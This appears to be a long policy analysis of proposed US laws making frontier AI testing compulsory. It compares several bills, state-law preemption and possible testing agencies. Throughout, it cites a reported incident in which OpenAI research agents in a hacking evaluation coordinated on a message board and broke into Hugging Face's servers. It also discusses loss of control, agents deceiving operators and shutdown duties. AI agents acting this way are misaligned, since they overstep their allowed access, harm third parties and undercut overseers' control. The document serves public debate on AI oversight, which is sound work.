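| When the duty applies | Would it have covered Internal Model 1? | Main difficulty |
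|---|---|---|
| Before public release | No | It misses training and internal use |
| Before a large training run | Only if the run was above the legal threshold | There is no finished model to test |
| Before internal use, including hacking tests | Yes | Companies use many versions, and the law would have to say which ones count |
| After a serious incident or a loss of containment | Yes, perhaps from late May | Staff have to recognize the incident and report it |
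| All the time, through assessors inside the company | Yes, if they could see the tests | It is expensive and exposes company secrets |

The best candidates for a mandate are a duty that begins before internal use and another that begins after an incident. The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. If OpenAI had been required to report such an alert within three days, a regulator would have had about 11 days to ask questions or demand that the evaluation stop.

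That calculation is optimistic, because the staff on call did not think the evaluation needed to stop. The team that saw the message board in May had not made its importance clear to the people leading the July response. Outside assessors might have connected what happened in May and July, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment inside companies, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident.

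OpenAI has adopted something close to an internal-use trigger. Lehane wrote that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, before "broader internal deployment". This suggests such a rule is practical. But OpenAI sets the standard and judges the result itself, and a model may already have gone through hacking tests by then.

The incident also complicates the case for more testing, because it happened during a test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack, and a high score would have been little evidence of whether its own network could contain them. A mandate that required developers to run more tests with safeguards off, but set no rules for containment, could make another break-in more likely.

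METR has called for independent investigations after incidents of this kind. The Decoder reported that investigators would need to find out which models took part, whether any agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing basic facts earlier.

### Weak tests and false assurance

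Critics of a mandate can point out that the science of testing is immature. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Tests also can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so government approval might lead customers to trust a model more than they should.

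This objection is strong against a pass mark but much weaker against a duty to give testers access and let them report what they find. A confirmed attack is useful evidence even if the rest of the test is poor. Testers also need practice on new models to improve their methods, and companies can currently deny them that practice.

Still, careful wording would remove only some of the danger. A report might say only that one version of a model failed certain tasks, while the company advertised the model as government-tested. A developer facing a lawsuit might also use a clean report in its defense.

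### Delay and competition with China

The administration's main objection is that regulation would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Trump accused Congress of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business", and he answered the executives who had called for a slowdown by saying that strong regulation would bankrupt them.

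How much a mandate would slow companies depends on its design. The Center estimated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed the American frontier by only four months on hacking. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of that lead if it delayed everything a company did, but a developer can train its next model while a finished one is under review. If every version waited 30 days, customers would always be 30 days behind what the company had finished. That gap would grow only if models arrived faster than testers could review them.

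A delayed release also delays revenue, and a company could lose customers if a review is long or unpredictable. Supporters reply that rules can help American companies sell their products. Lehane argued that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust the technology enough to use it. That is plausible for banks and hospitals, but less so for customers who mainly want a cheap model.

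Some delay may be worth accepting even if it reduces the lead. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The polling is about safety rules in general, so it is weak evidence of how long people would wait for a particular test.

### Small developers and large ones

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, security staff and test engineers over far more revenue than a small one can. Critics close to the White House say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

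The usual answer is to apply the mandate only above a threshold. Belfield expected that only a few companies would be able to carry out frontier training runs, each doing so once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. Lehane also wants to spare startups and researchers far from the frontier.

A threshold protects a small company only until the company crosses it. A challenger that trains its first frontier model would face the same testing process as OpenAI, with less money and no experience. The government could help by paying for the tests or publishing its methods in advance. It would also have to keep raising a threshold based on computing power, as Belfield proposed, or ordinary models would eventually cross it.

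OpenAI has a commercial motive, so its proposals deserve careful reading. But it also asked that frontier rules not become a way to restrict open-weight models, which compete with it, and that request does not fit a simple plan to shut out rivals. The present system also favors large companies, since the White House briefed a few of them on a testing framework that it has not published.

### Political misuse

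A government that can delay a model can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or to demand changes unrelated to safety. The White House recognized a version of this danger in March, when it asked Congress to ban government pressure on AI companies to alter content for partisan reasons, according to Gold (2026), in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that presenting model safety as a matter of national security favors executive discretion and secrecy.

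Supporters of a mandate can reply that the power already exists, since the administration held back models from two companies in 2026 without a testing law. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, meet deadlines and give reasons that a court could review.

That reply works only if the statute replaces the informal power. If Congress added a compulsory test and left the export controls and private pressure as they were, an administration that wanted to hurt a company would have one more way to do it. The statute would also give a future president a standing reason to demand access to every important model before release, including models from companies that had refused to work with the military.

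### Models beyond the law's reach

An American testing law could not compel a Chinese developer to hand over an unreleased model. Congress could restrict the sale of an untested foreign model in the United States, but people elsewhere could still use it, and anyone could copy open weights once they were online. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that many outside models, including open ones, would soon have comparable abilities. On this view, a mandate would burden the companies most willing to cooperate but would not reach the models that worry people most.

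A mandate could not keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long, as the objection says, but it could provide a warning. If open models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, as the Center's estimates in 2026 suggest, a test of an American model today gives some idea of what anyone will be able to download next year. Companies and agencies could use those months to repair their systems. Lehane cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, on this "defenders window", in which defenders can use the best models before attackers have anything as good.

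American developers release open weights too, and a law could apply to those models before they are published. OpenAI argues that open models should be regulated lightly because most of them compete on cost and control rather than frontier ability. A threshold based on ability would already exempt those models. It would cover the rare open model that was as capable as the best closed ones, for which a test after release would come too late.

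### Whether existing law is enough

Trump wrote that the government can catch bad behavior "very easily" with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", in a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate crimes involving AI but would not act as a technology regulator, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump announces ‘AI Force’, plans to appoint ‘AI Czar’*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the people at the labs" have to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Gold reported that where rules are necessary, the White House wants existing regulators to write them for their own industries.

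This approach has advantages. Courts can deal with harms that no test designer anticipated, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. A health regulator probably knows more about a medical AI product than a general AI office would.

It fits the Hugging Face incident poorly, though. Criminal law on computer break-ins generally depends on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says that no human directed its agents' dangerous actions. Hugging Face might do better with a civil claim for negligence, but that would come after the damage. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company no extra reason for care once the possible harm exceeds what it could pay. And no industry regulator is responsible for a general model's hacking ability until somebody uses it against a bank or a power grid.

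Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained that the administration had resisted safeguards "without offering a serious alternative". The government's own conduct supports him to some extent. Officials restricted Anthropic's models because of what they could do, without waiting for someone to commit a crime.

### Drugs, aircraft and cars

Both sides compare AI with products that the government already regulates. Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House AI adviser, said in July that the administration would not create an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com news item. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the clearest American example of prior approval. A company must show it that a new drug is safe and effective before selling the drug. The company pays for the trials, and the FDA reviews the evidence.

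The FDA regulates a drug long before it goes on sale. A company must generally submit its plans and wait 30 days before first giving an experimental drug to people, and the agency can stop the trial. A similar rule for AI could have applied to OpenAI's internal tests.

A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can change an AI model every few weeks or give it new tools. A clinical trial can also measure the outcome the regulator cares about, the health of patients like those who will take the drug, while AI testers have to infer real harm from simulated attacks. Drug trials often take years, and a model would be replaced before a review of that length ended. In one respect, the comparison with drugs supports stricter rules for AI, because most of a drug's risks fall on patients who have agreed to take it, while an AI model can harm people who never agreed to use it.

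Aircraft designs also need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies a design after the manufacturer has shown that it meets the rules. The agency lets some manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, which saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how the arrangement can fail. The FAA approved it in 2017 as a modification of an older design. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and later investigations found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. An AI regulator would face similar problems, since developers employ most of the experts and often present a new model as an update. The National Transportation Safety Board is a precedent for what METR wants after AI incidents. It investigates crashes independently and publishes its findings, but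 it doesn't certify aircraft.

The popular comparison with cars is misleading if the aim is prior approval, because car makers don't need the government's approval to sell a new model. They certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some of the cars to check them, investigates defects and can order a recall. The agency uses the government's crash tests, which the Associated Press contrasted with AI testing, to inform the public and set safety standards.

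For AI, the equivalent would be a federal standard, a signed declaration from the developer and government checks after release, with penalties for a false declaration. This would cause little delay. It could work quite well for a closed model, which its developer can repair or withdraw for every user at once, but it would not work for open weights. It also relies on problems showing up while the damage is still limited. Car defects usually become apparent through a series of separate crashes, but there might be no such warning before a model helped someone start an epidemic.

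None of these systems depends mainly on monitoring how a company uses a product it never sells. For that, Charnock and colleagues look to nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors work on site. A bank examiner can look at a bank's internal controls as well as its loans. An AI inspector with similar access could have asked OpenAI in June why its agents had a message board.

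## What the proposed mandates would require

No proposal to make testing compulsory has become law. Three bills before Congress in early December 2026 would require developers to let outsiders examine their models or their companies, and a senior senator had published principles for another bill. The proposals differ most over whether developers must wait for the review before releasing a model. The American AI Security Act could delay a release by up to 60 days, while the FRONTIER Act would not require developers to wait.

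Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, MeriTalk reported. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four other House members, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The principles come from Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

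| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Cantwell principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced bill, before two House committees | Introduced bill, in committee; Trahan outlined revisions on November 19 | Introduced bill | Outline of October 7, 2026, without bill text |
| Coverage | "Covered foundation models", under rules from the Commerce Department | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; outside assessment only for the largest | Developers of "advanced" AI systems | Frontier models subject to NIST standards |
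| Trigger | First release, and deployment after a substantial modification | For the developer's own report, each new or substantially modified model; for outside assessment, the developer's size | Deployment | None needed, because testing is continuous |
| Access | The model, and information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | Records, staff, systems and other necessary information | Detailed information on training, design and other aspects | Left to a future bill |
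| Tester | National Security Agency (NSA) | Licensed private organization | Energy Department program | Government and third parties |
| Time | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | A report at least every six months | No review period in the deployment clause | Continuous |
| If the tester is late | The developer may deploy | Deployment does not wait for the assessment | Not covered by the deployment clause | Left to a future bill |

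### Which developers and which dangers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and the duties accumulate as a company grows.

- A **frontier developer** has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the general threshold in the 2023 executive order. It must publish a report on each model it deploys and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
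- A **large frontier developer** has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and normally send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months.
- A **very large frontier developer** has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body with a government license, to assess it continuously.

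A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, unless an affiliate supplied the revenue. If it had also deployed nothing, it would not have to publish a report, and its main remaining duty would be to report incidents, which is odd given the bill's emphasis on internal use.

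An earlier version of the legislation, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft dated June 4, used a simpler test. It put its main duties on companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies above that threshold. The July bill would also cover smaller companies that spend heavily, but only for the lighter duties.

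The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

The American AI Security Act leaves more to officials. The Commerce Department would write the regulations on covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Officials can update a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute, but Commerce officials who disliked the mandate could write the rules narrowly or slowly.

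The bills also cover different dangers. The NSA would examine abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, whereas President Trump's June order covers only hacking. The FRONTIER Act adds the danger of models evading human control. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

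That definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. An assessor could not rely on a high score on a biology quiz, because the answers might all be in textbooks. The assessor would have to show what the model adds, which is harder to measure.

### Review before release, or continuous assessment

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it with substantial modifications. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. Of the three bills, this one comes closest to requiring prior approval.

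The FRONTIER Act lets the developer decide when to release a model. By the time it deploys the model, the developer must publish a report giving the results of its own assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which it used outsiders. Nobody has to approve the report. If the developer deploys the model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it may send the report to the Under Secretary instead of publishing it.

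The outside assessment follows a different schedule. In it, the verification organization judges the developer's safety framework, its governance, how it monitors risks and what it does about them. This is more like reviewing a safety case than testing one model. The bill does not require the organization to run tests. License applicants must propose benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements, so the amount of testing would depend on the regulations.

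The assessor has to apply a difficult standard, under which a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests of hacking or biology can help estimate the risk, though not very precisely. They don't measure the benefits, which a developer would have every reason to estimate generously.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger on models that never go on sale. Its assessors would have to consider the risks from internal use, so they could have examined the research model that broke into Hugging Face, assuming OpenAI met the size tests. A developer would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. "Loss of control" of a model counts as such an incident. The bill does not define the phrase, so the OpenAI staff who let the evaluation continue after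 the alert of June 27 might not have thought it applied.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the day the Under Secretary first licensed an organization with room for a client, so their duty to be assessed would never begin if no organization qualified. If licensing took six months, the first compulsory assessment might not begin until two years after the law passed.

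The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to establish its program within the department. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's duties, which include giving the government detailed information about the system. In the version introduced in the U.S. Senate, the clause that forbids deployment penalizes anyone who refuses to cooperate, but it does not require a system to reach a particular test result.

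That program would partly be an experiment in regulation. According to the news aggregator Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, it would include red-teaming and help outside groups carry out evaluations. The results would go to the developers and inform a permanent evaluation framework that the Energy Secretary would design. Learning first has some merit because the tests are so immature, but companies would have to comply with the program before anyone knew the permanent rules.

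### What the reviewers could see

The wording on access matters as much as the number of days, because testers need more than the finished product to judge what a model can do.

The FRONTIER Act would give assessors broad access. A very large developer would have to give its assessor timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else reasonably necessary. An assessor could argue that this includes a version of the model with reduced safeguards, or even the weights, although that clause mentions neither. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor would have to describe any material limit on access in its report, so the government would know about it.

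The NSA would get the model itself and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, both of which the Center now receives only if a company agrees. It is less clear how far the duty would reach inside a company. A developer could satisfy a duty to provide "access" with a link to the finished product, unless the regulations specified an unprotected version, enough computing time and someone to answer questions.

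NIST has no guaranteed part in either bill's reviews. The FRONTIER Act does not mention NIST or the Center. The June draft had given oversight to the Center, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), but the July bill gives it to the new Under Secretary. NIST's guidance could still have an indirect role, because a developer's safety framework must explain how it incorporates widely accepted national practices. Cantwell's principles would give NIST the most to do, since it would write the standards everyone else tested against.

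### What happens when the government is late

If the government missed the American AI Security Act's deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This rule would protect companies from delays caused by a staff shortage at the agency or by somebody in the White House who dislikes them. The unexplained delay of GPT-5.6 gives developers reason to want such a rule.

Because silence counts as approval, the public bears the risk of a mistake. A reviewer that ran out of time on the most complicated model would have to let it through, even though complicated models most need a long examination. Congress could have chosen the opposite rule and treated silence as refusal. That would be safer if reviews were always honest and well staffed, but it would also let officials block a model by doing nothing.

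The time allowed is fairly long by current standards. Sixty calendar days is about twice the period given as appropriate for most evaluations in the European code of practice, and even 30 days is several times what some outside testers have had. Whether that would be enough depends on how many models arrived at once and how prepared the NSA was.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by separating assessment from release, so a late report would not delay a product's release. But the assessment would not protect people who used the product before the report was finished, unless officials used the bill's separate emergency powers.

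### One model under three proposals

Suppose a very large developer releases a model on March 1. By June 1, further training has made the model better at finding software flaws, and the developer wants to let customers fine-tune the new version for the first time.

Under the American AI Security Act, the company would already have gone through one review before March 1. It would need another if the regulations counted these changes as substantial. If the 30 days started when the NSA got access on June 1, the first deadline would be July 1, and an extension would move it to July 31. If the NSA finished in time and recommended, for example, a stronger filter on hacking requests, the company would generally have to add the filter before deploying the new version. If the NSA had not finished by July 31, the company could deploy the new version anyway. Customers could presumably use the March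 version throughout the review.

If a company made changes on this scale every three months, its newest version would be unavailable about a third of the time with 30-day reviews and about two-thirds of the time with 60-day reviews. The company could save up its changes for one large release. It could also split them into pieces too small to count as substantial, and the regulations would have to anticipate that.

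Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release the new version on June 1 if it published its report by then. The bill gives a new fine-tuning service as an example of a substantial modification, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The extra training is less clearly covered, because the definition concerns a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. A model that got better at hacking but had no new features might fall outside the definition unless it counted as a new model. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write criteria, and whether such training counts would be one of the first questions to settle.

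The verification organization might not be due to report until the autumn. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment because of the modification. The organization might also conclude by itself that its earlier approval no longer held. If it did so on June 15, the timetable would run as follows:

- by June 22, the organization sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the company;
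- by June 29, the company describes how it will respond;
- by July 6, the organization gives its opinion on that response;
- by July 13, the company sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary.

The modified model could be on sale for all of those six weeks. The FRONTIER Act would get the organization's warning to the Under Secretary by June 22, before the first deadline in the NSA's review, but customers would already have the model.

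Cantwell's principles call for continuous testing, so testers would already be at work when the company started its changes. One of her committee's aides told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that national security experts might test a model's ability to design weapons, while third parties might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Nobody has written the bill that would determine whether the company could release the new version on June 1.

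### Bills that leave testing voluntary

Two other bills would establish the Center in law without requiring companies to submit their models. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cantwell helped to introduce in February, would have the Center develop voluntary standards. NIST would have to build capacity for red-teaming and for the defensive exercises known as blue-teaming, MeriTalk reported. The bill would also create places to test AI systems at the national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The developer in the example above could use these resources in March and June but would not have to.

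The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is a similar House bill. A substitute text dated June 22, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of enactment, which would rename the Center again. The short summary on the committee's page, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, mentions identifying risks and improving coordination between government and industry, but no duty to hand over a model.

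These bills could still matter to a later mandate, because Congress could more easily give new powers to an office that already exists in statute. In February Cantwell was sponsoring voluntary standards, but by October she wanted compulsory ones with continuous testing and independent audits.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a different kind of duty in the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill leaves out incidents during structured testing and systems that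 a company does not offer to third parties. It might therefore miss a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened less than two weeks before Lieu introduced the bill. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further than a testing mandate. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

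### Outlines and talks

Two proposals are called the SAFE AI Act, and neither has been introduced as a bill. Senator Mark Warner included one in a wider AI framework in July. His version, which is closer to NIST's existing work, would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models and would prohibit software designed to get around AI safety controls. The other is a House proposal from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they released an outline in November. An outline can attract supporters because it leaves open the questions that divide them, such as who pays for a delay.

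Senate Republican leader John Thune said in the autumn that he was working on an AI bill. Cantwell was not involved in negotiating it. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. That could mean licensed verifiers like those in the FRONTIER Act, but Cruz was describing a principle and had not published bill text. He also said that a federal standard would have to deal with the growing number of differing state laws.

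### Floor or ceiling

Cruz's condition has divided supporters of federal rules more than any question about testing. Congress can preempt, or override, state law. A federal floor would override only weaker state rules, while a ceiling would override stricter ones too.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate the people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. According to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary names three state laws that the bill would displace: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

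The bill's federal duties would apply only to developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its limit on state law would protect companies that build any AI model. A developer just below the threshold could therefore escape both federal and state rules on catastrophic risk. The bill would also block any state requirement that a developer get approval before release, or give outsiders access to a model, as part of a review of catastrophic risks. States could not create their own testing mandates, and the bill would not create a federal one that applies before release.

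The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Utah's HB 286, a state bill that failed in 2026, would have allowed 15 days, and another state might require a report within 24 hours. If the Act set a ceiling on state requirements, neither state rule could apply. If it set a floor, the stricter 24-hour rule could still apply, but the 15-day rule could not.

The stricter law would not always be so easy to identify. A state might require faster reports but less thorough audits, or audit every developer but only once every two years. A court or an official would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raised this question about Trahan's plan for a floor.

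Industry argues for a ceiling because complying with many laws is costly. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued at a debate on December 1 that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

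The argument about small businesses is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety, because most of the 1,134 bills presumably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and the proposed duties fall mainly on companies that can afford lawyers. Conflicting rules could still do harm, for instance if two states required different tests of the same model. A federal floor would not prevent this, because states could add their own requirements. Since a developer usually offers one model nationwide, the strictest large state might in effect set the rule for the whole country.

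Opponents of a ceiling doubt that Congress would keep the federal rules up to date. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). He was responding to the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's but has no expiry date, so the concern about outdated rules applies to it more strongly.

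Trahan moved toward the critics on November 19 with a new summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", but she has not released the text. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reports that she also plans to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

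The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A presidential order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department group to challenge these laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has that power. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House also intervened against Utah's HB 286, telling a state legislator that the bill was "unfixable". The bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate.

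### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The new Congress opens in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then expires. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills and could change them.

Little is likely to pass before then. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that Congress could combine the parts of his AI package for a December vote. By then, 11 bills carrying most of the package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass his Kill Switch Act in the remaining weeks, but it has not left its committee either.

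From January, supporters of binding rules will have much more control over what comes to a vote. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, with a federal floor. Gottheimer has said the new Congress could legislate on national security and accountability for rogue AI agents, among other areas. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, already had more than two dozen House members in November.

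Voters gave them some encouragement. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, and many of those voters may have cared more about data centers near their homes than about testing frontier models.

Democrats do not yet agree among themselves. In June the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, who include Lieu and Gottheimer, rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft as a basis for talks. Several committees could also claim jurisdiction over AI. The American AI Security Act alone went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel that might take work from their committees.

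Most Senate legislation also needs 60 votes to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. That seems possible, since Hawley has backed a testing bill and Todd Young of Indiana sponsored the bill that would codify the Center.

Trump opposes compulsory rules, and his veto would be a much higher obstacle. Overriding it would take two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, about a quarter of the Republicans there. In mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors across both parties.

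Preemption of state laws is the obvious concession to offer Trump in exchange for his signature. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which industry also wants. But Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules strong enough to satisfy them, and many other Democrats probably would too. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would keep those Democrats' support but give the White House much less.

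A ceiling would not win over every Republican either. Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote is good evidence that Republicans dislike a ban that puts nothing in place of the state laws, but weaker evidence about a ceiling that comes with real federal duties, because senators have never voted on one.

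Supporters could attach a narrow testing duty to a bill that the president wants to sign. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill in this way. The American AI Security Act, which focuses on national security and gives the defense agencies the main role, would suit that route better than the FRONTIER Act. Until such a bill passes, states can continue to write their own rules, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in the November elections.

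## Who should run the tests

The bills before Congress would have the NSA, the Energy Department or licensed private organizations test frontier models, although NIST's Center has been testing them since 2024. Congress could instead leave the job with the Center, or have NIST write the standards and accredited private laboratories do the testing, the arrangement already used for encryption products. The choice would affect how skilled the testers are, what secrets they can use and how much companies are willing to show them.

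### Four possible testers

The table compares the main options. The new office could be the Under Secretary that the FRONTIER Act would create, or a separate agency.

| | NIST's Center | Accredited private laboratories, using NIST standards | A security or energy agency | A new office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on language models, weaker on weapons | Strong at a few firms, untested at others | Strong on real attacks or weapons, with less of a record on frontier models | Has to hire people or take over the Center's staff |
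| Clearances | Leads unclassified tests and needs help with classified ones | Most firms would need them | Routine | Takes time to arrange |
| Independence | Takes no fees from developers, but answers to political appointees | Depends on who picks and pays the laboratory | Takes no fees from developers, but may want to use the models | Depends on the statute |
| Speed | Can start at once, within the limits of its staff | Can grow with demand, but government review may cause delays | Has to build a larger testing team | Slowest to start |
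| Companies' willingness to share | Some already provide unprotected models | Fairly high under contract, apart from trade secrets | Lower if companies distrust the agency's other aims | Lower if the office can also punish them |

The best reason to give the Center the job is its expertise. According to Transformer, its technical staff are reputed to be among the strongest in Washington, and in July they included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But only people with security clearances could write and mark some of the tests. The NSA can base a hacking test on unpublished methods, and scientists at the Energy Department's weapons laboratories can tell whether an answer about a nuclear device is dangerously accurate.

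Most of the work in an evaluation, such as elicitation and checking transcripts for cheating, doesn't require classified information. Specialists with security clearances could help the Center with particular tests, as members of the TRAINS Taskforce already do, without taking over the rest.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest that the Center doesn't. Part of its job is to break into foreign networks, so it might have a use for a model's hacking ability or for an unfixed flaw. A company with foreign customers may be reluctant to give such an agency an unprotected model and a list of its weaknesses. The Energy Department's conflict is milder. Transformer reported that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could end up testing its own partners.

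### Separating testing from enforcement

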